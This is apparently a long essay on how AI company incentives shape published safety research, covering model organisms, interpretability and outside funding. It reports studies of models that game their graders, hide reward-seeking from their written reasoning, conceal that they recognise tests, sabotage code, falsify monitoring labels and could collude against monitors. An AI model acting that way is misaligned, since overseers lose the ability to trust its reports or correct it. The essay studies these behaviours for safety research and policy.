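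Companies also have little incentive to publish research on model organisms, which are small models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study them. The name comes from biology, where researchers study mice to learn about humans. A company that announces it has trained a deceptive model may alarm the public. Its findings could prompt new regulation or help a court decide that the company knew about a danger and ignored it. The research also teaches developers little about improving their products.

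Incentives can also lead a company to study a problem in the wrong way. Regulators increasingly require safety evaluations, so companies have a reason to develop their own and to make them easy to pass. Nine papers on evaluations are therefore weaker evidence of good coverage than nine papers on a subject where the company has no stake in the result.

The analysis explains human feedback well but interpretability poorly. Delaney and colleagues thought that interpretability did little for a company's reputation with customers and that its economic benefits were indirect, yet it was the second-largest category. They suggest that Anthropic's values and history may explain this. They left companies' values out of the analysis because it was unclear how a general concern about safety would affect the choice between research topics. That omission also affected their forecast for model organisms.

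### Testing the forecast

The forecast was tentative and contained no numbers. A precise test would apply the same rules to papers from August 2024 onwards, but the totals would be hard to compare because companies have changed where they publish. OpenAI launched an alignment blog in December 2025, and its introductory post, *Hello World*, says the aim is to share work that "otherwise wouldn't have been published". In *Announcing*, a post about the launch, an OpenAI researcher recalled finding more safety research inside the company than expected, often too short or informal for the main blog. A rise in OpenAI's output after 2025 could therefore come from research it would previously have kept in-house.

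The blog posts are not full papers, so repeating the count strictly would leave most of them out. Individual examples can still show that a company has worked on a problem, but not what share of its research goes to that problem.

#### Model organisms

All three companies now use model organisms. Adam Jermyn and colleagues describe how Anthropic's alignment and interpretability teams trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams of researchers who did not know the objective to investigate the model. Three of the four found that it had learned to exploit errors in the reward models used for RLHF. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues tested another Anthropic tool on a deliberately misaligned model. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends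 finding a model organism's hidden goal as a test of interpretability methods. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and similar behaviour, used model organisms to check a new way of measuring how RL changes a model.

A repeat of the original count might still find few papers on model organisms, because each paper gets only one category. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' paper, for example, would probably go under interpretability. In 2024, too, some papers that used model organisms may have been put in other categories. Delaney and colleagues discuss, under power-seeking, an experiment in which a model learned to rewrite its own reward function, though they note that it overlaps with model organisms. Their figure of 1% therefore covers only papers mainly about model organisms, and more papers probably used one.

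The forecast failed mostly because model organisms turned out to be useful for other research. A team building a lie detector needs a model it knows is lying, and a team that audits models before release needs to practice on one with a known fault. Google DeepMind's researchers add that the technique has improved. Developers can now give a model a hidden goal by training it on invented documents, which makes realistic test cases easier to produce. Delaney and colleagues knew that model organisms could be used to test safety techniques, but when they weighed companies' incentives, they counted research as useful only if it would improve products. They acknowledged that Anthropic, whose researchers pioneered the method, might continue with it regardless of incentives.

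#### Safety by design and multi-agent safety

The forecast for safety by design looks better. One approach in this category, guaranteed safe AI, aims to prove mathematically that a system's risk stays below a set level. Arb Research, a consultancy, reviewed technical AI safety work in 2025 and listed some of the people and organisations behind each approach. For guaranteed safe AI, it named the British government's research agency ARIA, the non-profit LawZero and academics such as Stuart Russell, but none of the three companies. ARIA had committed £59 million to the subject by 2024. Arb's researchers spent only about two hours on each entry and did not try to list everyone, so a company project could be missing.

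The reason for the neglect also remains. Deep learning keeps producing better products, and a company that switched to a less developed approach would risk falling behind.

For multi-agent safety, Arb Research again named mostly people outside the three companies, but it listed DeepMind among the funders. Companies have more reason to study the problem than they did in 2024, because they now sell agents that may deal with other companies' agents. If two shopping agents get stuck in a loop of bids, customers will complain to the companies that sold the agents. But it may be hard to establish which agent caused a failure, and Delaney and colleagues expected that uncertainty to weaken the incentive. A list of names and funders can't show which of these pressures has been stronger.

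#### The categories expected to grow

Several company publications from 2026 fit the prediction of more work on unlearning and power-seeking. A July 2026 study on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a way to confine dangerous knowledge to separate language model modules that developers can switch off. This serves the same purpose as unlearning, but developers plan for the knowledge in advance instead of removing it later. Another post from that month presents four case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code, helped with fraud, falsified labels meant for monitoring AI, and coached whistleblowers.

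Anthropic's *Alignment* page also lists an October 2026 report on unintended actions by Claude during tests and in the company's own use. Delaney and colleagues had expected research on power-seeking to increase once models were capable enough for the problem to appear in practice. Sabotage and fraud are not always attempts to gain power, but the same reasoning applies, because a company has an incentive to study misbehaviour it finds in its own systems.

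Human feedback probably still gets more effort than any other safety approach, even if it doesn't lead in papers. Arb Research estimated that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff worked on what it calls iterative alignment, improving a model's behaviour by adjusting its outputs during training. The estimate is rough and includes much ordinary product development, but no other safety approach is so directly linked to what companies sell.

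### Measuring reward-seeking

Research on reward hacking used to focus on what a system did, such as scanning the same parcel a hundred times. Some researchers now study whether language models learn to tailor their behaviour to the grader, the process that scores their answers. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it has learned about the grader's preferences. Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking because a reward-seeking model behaves well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour, so it can look exactly like a model that does what its developers want.

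To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what the model had learned about the grader and watched whether its behaviour changed.

1. They wrote two sets of invented documents. In one, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the preferences are the other way round.
2. They trained one copy of the model on each set.
3. They gave both copies a coding task in which the model had promised to be honest and could finish only by breaking the promise.

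A model that followed the leadership's wishes would break its promise more often after the second set of documents, while one that followed the grader would break it more often after the first. The researchers did not simply state the preferences in the prompt, because the model might have found them implausible or recognised the test. They tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

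| Version of o3 | Promise broken, grader rewards completion | Promise broken, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version depended far more on the grader's supposed preference. With about 300 attempts behind each figure, chance can't explain the change. Højmark and colleagues tested whether later models might respond more strongly to any invented document, no matter whose preferences it describes. They used 14 coding tests with harmless style preferences, such as single or double quotation marks. When the documents set the grader against users or developers, the late versions followed the grader more than the early ones did. When the documents set two other parties against each other, the results changed comparatively little. A general increase in suggestibility is therefore an unlikely explanation.

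Someone reading only the model's written reasoning would have missed some of this behaviour. In separate tests, the two versions discussed the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%, so in at least 7% of transcripts they acted without explicitly reasoning about the grader.

The researchers also compared OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with a model organism, a copy that others had trained to cheat on tests. The original shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the copy by 86. Learning to cheat in one setting apparently made the model more responsive to graders in general.

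These results come mainly from one training run, and the strength of the trend varied between tests. Because the run had no safety training, the 87% figure doesn't apply to the o3 that OpenAI released. The study is mainly valuable for showing that ordinary RL can produce the problem as a side effect.

Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to get worse because following the grader works in almost every training environment. Suppose a model trains on 100 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one of them earns extra reward 1% of the time, while working out what the grader rewards may help with all 100. Van der Weij and colleagues, from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, developed a mathematical account of this in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026). They predict that, for a given amount of computing power, varied training favours strategies that carry over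 between environments, including reward-seeking. If they are right, adding more kinds of task, a common remedy for narrow tricks, could encourage reward-seeking.

Outside researchers could not have run Højmark and colleagues' experiments on o3 without OpenAI's help, because OpenAI does not release intermediate versions of the model. In this case, company access made a safety question answerable, and the company decided which outsiders could answer it.

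### Interpretability with quicker pay-offs

Anthropic and Google DeepMind still research interpretability, but both have changed what they use it for. For years, the main aim was to reverse-engineer a neural network, which means explaining its behaviour completely in terms of its parts and how they interact. A popular tool was the sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of them active at once. Researchers hoped that each feature would correspond to a concept such as "deception".

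By December 2025, Google DeepMind's team had moved away from this goal, partly because the results were disappointing. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged progress by how accurately the autoencoders reproduced a model's activity. On practical tasks, the autoencoders often did no better than simpler methods. For example, the researchers had expected detectors built on the autoencoders' features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but the detectors mostly did not. The features were still good for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

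The team's main example of a better approach comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. Jack Lindsey's group measured how the model's internal activity differed between two contrasting prompts, then subtracted a signal based on that difference while the model took the tests. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. The researchers discovered that their tests had been giving a false result without needing a full explanation of the model.

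Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar change official. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

- Models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who monitor only the text may miss problems. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.
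- AI systems have misbehaved in serious ways, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what led the model to act as it did.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoder is an example of the newer work. It consists of two language models. The first receives a list of numbers recording the internal activity of the model under study and writes a verbal description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so a description that omits important information scores badly. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases in which the model had recognized that it was being tested but had not said so.

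The reward does not require the descriptions to be true or even readable. As with a chatbot, RL could in principle train the two models to score well without doing what was intended, in this case by developing a private code that reconstructs the numbers but misleads human readers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods.

The change of direction fits the incentives that Delaney and colleagues described. They had expected companies to prefer the human feedback methods that brought benefits soonest, and the same preference has now appeared in interpretability. Counting papers by category would not reveal the change, because papers on reverse-engineering and papers on monitoring both count as interpretability. Commercial motives are not the only explanation, though. Both teams present the change as a response to safety problems, and Google DeepMind's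 researchers particularly value work that brings benefits within two to five years, in case very powerful AI arrives by then. Anthropic's team has also continued some basic research on how models think and generalise.

### Whether academic safety work moved the same way

Google DeepMind's team called on researchers in industry and academia to take the same practical approach. If many university groups agreed, this would be a clear case of a company influencing which safety problems academics study. The evidence so far suggests only a partial shift. In 2025, Arb Research listed practical interpretability as a separate research area, but it still named people working on the older goal of reverse-engineering, including university researchers such as David Bau and Yonatan Belinkov, as well as Chris Olah of Anthropic and Leo Gao of OpenAI.

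Universities can follow some parts of the change more easily than others. Interpretability suits them fairly well, as Delaney and colleagues note, because it produces publishable results and much of it doesn't require the largest models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also released their code and trained versions of their tool for popular open models. But without access from the company, academics can't examine the internal activity of Claude after a security incident or compare versions of o3 from different stages of training. They have to study those problems in open models, which may misbehave in different ways.

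Academics and non-profits have continued to work on safety by design, which the companies mostly leave alone. The same seems to be true of theoretical research on how AI systems interact. Different incentives seem to explain this division better than one sector following the other, since a university researcher can spend ten years on a proof that would never improve a product.

Ideas have also moved from outside researchers to companies. In February 2025, a group led by Owain Evans of the non-profit Truthful AI reported that training a model to write insecure code could make it give harmful advice on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Four months later, OpenAI published a study of the effect's internal causes. The original experiment was cheap enough for a small group to run. Its misbehaving models were model organisms, one of the subjects that companies were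 expected to neglect.

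## Whether outside funders should fill the gaps companies leave

When companies publish little on a safety problem, governments and foundations could pay for the missing research. Delaney and colleagues give two reasons for funders to consider what companies already study. Money for work that companies would do anyway is partly wasted, and research on different approaches offers some protection if the companies' approaches fail.

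1. Companies publish little on the topic.
2. Their incentives are unlikely to change that.
3. The topic matters for safety.
4. Researchers outside the companies can make progress on it.
5. Public and philanthropic money should therefore go to it.

Delaney and colleagues don't conclude that outside funders should fill the gaps companies leave. They say their paper counts alone can't identify good funding opportunities, because a funder also has to consider how promising the research is, whether it could cause harm or bring other benefits, and which institutions are well placed to do it. The argument for filling a gap works differently for multi-agent safety, which deals with harm from interactions between AI systems, and for the study of deployed systems.

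### Whether the gap is real and will last

The count of zero company papers on multi-agent safety understates companies' interest, partly because it left out papers that DeepMind employees co-wrote but whose first author worked elsewhere. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind also sat on the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a non-profit that supports such research. A funder should therefore expect some company work on the topic.

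There is a clear gap in publications on deployed systems, but companies know far more than they publish. Strauss and colleagues point out that companies record prompts, errors and how long people keep using a product. An outside study might repeat something a company has already found, but it could still be worth funding because nobody outside the company can see or check its result.

Forecasts of what companies will neglect are unreliable. Companies took up model organisms within about two years of the prediction that they would not. They could also take up multi-agent safety now that they sell agents. But testing how different companies' systems interact may require the companies to work together, which could raise antitrust concerns or expose trade secrets. A university group could avoid some of these problems by buying ordinary access to several companies' agents and testing them against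 each other.

The incentives against publishing research on deployed systems look more likely to last. Logs that show bias or manipulation can become evidence in a lawsuit, so a company has reason to keep them private, however important the research question is.

### Whether few papers mean a neglected topic or a poor one

Multi-agent failures have already caused trouble in simpler systems. Delaney and colleagues cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs reacted to one another in unexpected ways and helped cause a brief loss of about a trillion dollars in share value. Collusion is another risk, because some safety plans use one AI model to monitor another and would fail if the two models cooperated against the people relying on them.

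An important problem can attract few papers because nobody knows how to solve it. Companies have never done much research on agent foundations, a field that tries to define concepts such as agency and optimisation mathematically. Delaney and colleagues note that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, historically one of the field's main proponents, moved away from it after growing pessimistic about getting results in time. A count of company papers would look the same whether companies had overlooked a good idea or correctly judged an idea unpromising.

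A funder can weigh a topic's neglect against its promise by estimating how much research a grant would add. Suppose a foundation could spend £10 million on either human feedback research or multi-agent research. If companies would have done 80% of the human feedback work anyway, but 10% of the multi-agent work, the grant would add £2 million of research in the first case and £9 million in the second. The multi-agent grant is then the better choice unless a pound of extra human feedback research is worth more than 4.5 times as much as a pound of extra multi-agent research. Both percentages and the relative value of the research are guesses, but the calculation shows that neglect alone isn't enough to choose a topic.

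Delaney and colleagues add that success is hard to predict, so funders should often back ideas that seem unlikely to work but would have a large effect if they did. They also recommend outside funding for safety evaluations. Companies already publish a good deal on this topic, but they have an incentive to write tests that their own models will pass, so independent work can be worth funding even where there is no shortage of papers.

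### What outsiders can study without a company's help

Much multi-agent research needs no special access. Researchers can run many copies of an open model, give them conflicting goals and observe whether they bargain, collude or get stuck. These experiments can test basic ideas cheaply, though they can't reproduce everything about commercial agents interacting at scale.

Deployed systems are harder to study from outside. Strauss and colleagues list four kinds of information that only companies hold: records of users' conversations, reports of safety incidents, the data and algorithms used to adjust models, and internal test results. More money wouldn't give outsiders this information. Without it, they mostly rely on incidents that reach the press and on small or old collections of chat logs.

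Outside funders could still pay for studies that recruit their own participants. For example, a hospital might introduce an AI assistant on some wards before others and compare the rates of medication errors. This would measure harm more directly than conversation logs, which show what people typed but seldom what happened to them afterwards. Such studies would work only for uses that an institution controls, so they would reveal little about people who confide in a chatbot at home.

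Some alignment research also depends on company access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind a recent attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development than outside testers usually get access.

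### Whether the money would reach neglected topics

University researchers may use outside money to study topics that companies already study, such as learning from human feedback. Papers with a company author receive about twice as many citations as others on similar topics, and most new AI doctoral graduates go to industry. A student who hopes to join an AI company therefore has good reason to spend a general safety grant on one of those topics. Funders who want researchers to study a neglected topic need to name it in the grant.

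Recent calls for proposals name a mixture of popular and neglected topics.

- Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in 2025. Its 21 areas included jailbreaks, interpretability and reward hacking, all of which companies also study. Multi-agent safety was not one of them.
- The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million. Its topics run from complexity theory and game theory to interpretability. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services are among its backers, so it isn't purely outside money.
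- The same institute announced an £8.5 million programme in 2024 for systemic safety, which concerns the settings in which people use AI. This is much closer to the study of deployed systems.
- ARIA, the British research agency, chose guaranteed safe AI, which the leading companies mostly leave alone.

Foundations, including the Omidyar Network, the Sloan Foundation and the McGovern Foundation, also supported the study by Strauss and colleagues that documented the gap in deployment research.

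Governments face three obstacles if they try to broaden research in this way. Their incentives favour AI that already looks profitable, especially if they believe they are in a race with other countries. Officials also know less than applicants do about the quality and originality of the proposed ideas. A group could relabel its existing work on agents as multi-agent safety, and reviewers might not notice. Finally, most public research budgets are small next to those of large technology companies.

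The difference in scale matters most if the aim is to redirect machine learning as a whole. A few million pounds would hardly change the amount of research on language models, but it could support a large part of a field that has only a few dozen specialists. To influence companies, governments would probably need regulation as well. Penalties for harmful failures, for example, would give companies a commercial reason to study those failures.

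### Opening usage data and public computers

Strauss and colleagues propose giving outsiders regular access to company records of high-risk applications. Companies would supply event logs, traces of how the system produced its outputs, and a description of each model's version, training and known limits. Three groups would receive different levels of access.

- Verified academics could study samples of limited size.
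- Accredited auditors could see more if they signed confidentiality agreements.
- Regulators could demand records, as they can with a subpoena.

The size limit would make rare harms hard to study. If a serious problem occurs in one conversation in 2,000, a sample of 20,000 contains about ten cases, too few to compare teenagers with adults. The proposal also calls for differential privacy, which adds random noise to hide whether a particular person is in the data. Noise that shifts a count by five would hardly affect a total of 10,000 but could halve a total of ten. Academics might therefore need larger samples for the questions that worry people most.

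Companies would also want protection from lawsuits over what they disclose. Strauss and colleagues suggest legal safe harbours and compare their scheme to American banking law, which requires banks to report suspicious activity and protects them from civil liability for reports made in good faith. The comparison supports access for regulators better than for academics, because the same law forbids disclosing that a report exists. A safe harbour for AI companies would have to allow publication, and lawmakers would have to decide whether people harmed by a product could still use the published findings in court.

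Public computing addresses a different shortage by letting academics train and examine larger models without asking a company. The United States began a pilot of its National AI Research Resource in 2024, and Britain opened the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol in 2025. These machines don't come with usage records, so they help little with research on deployed systems. Academics who gain the ability to train large models may also choose to work on the same topics as companies. Reserving some computing time for specific topics would reduce that risk.

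### Who chooses the questions when evaluators work inside companies

In late 2026, two companies began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, had received "employee-like access". The six-member team can publish its conclusions without a company veto, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but Anthropic can require redactions.

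Redactions can remove much of the evidence even when the conclusions stay. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that this had happened, so readers knew how much was missing, but they could not fully check the reasoning.

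Outside reviewers can still publish criticism that a company would rather avoid. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, but found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support it. One problem was that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

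OpenAI announced its version on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, the non-profit laboratory Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. These organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. This is an improvement on the contracts excerpted in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which required the company's written approval before publication.

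The terms differ among the four. Transluce describes its own most fully, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms for the others in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the questions | What the evaluators may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR follows its own approach to assessing risks from the company's models | Its conclusions, with non-public information redacted if Anthropic requires it |
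| METR at OpenAI | METR sets priorities within one agreed training run | Its findings, subject to OpenAI's general rules |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | The agreement covers four questions about models subverting oversight | Two reports; anything learned from talking to staff needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The agreement covers OpenAI's internal alignment tests, and OpenAI decides on any extra access | Its own report, without results on models used only inside the company |
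| Goodfire at OpenAI | The work mainly serves OpenAI's researchers | Findings as the collaboration proceeds |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that evaluators would get employee-like access, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

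Philanthropic money could make these arrangements more independent. Delaney and colleagues worry that evaluators paid by companies will write easy tests to be hired again. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, and METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says METR accepts none for its risk assessments. But both still depend on companies for access, which may make an evaluator hesitate to offend a company even if it doesn't need the company's money. OpenAI, for example, must approve the Transluce staff who take part in the pilot.

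Embedded evaluators also do little for the two neglected topics. OpenAI's first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, which leaves out the effects of its products on the public. None of the four covers interactions between different companies' agents. Funders who care about these topics would still have to pay for separate research and, for deployed systems, press companies to release the data or lawmakers to require it.
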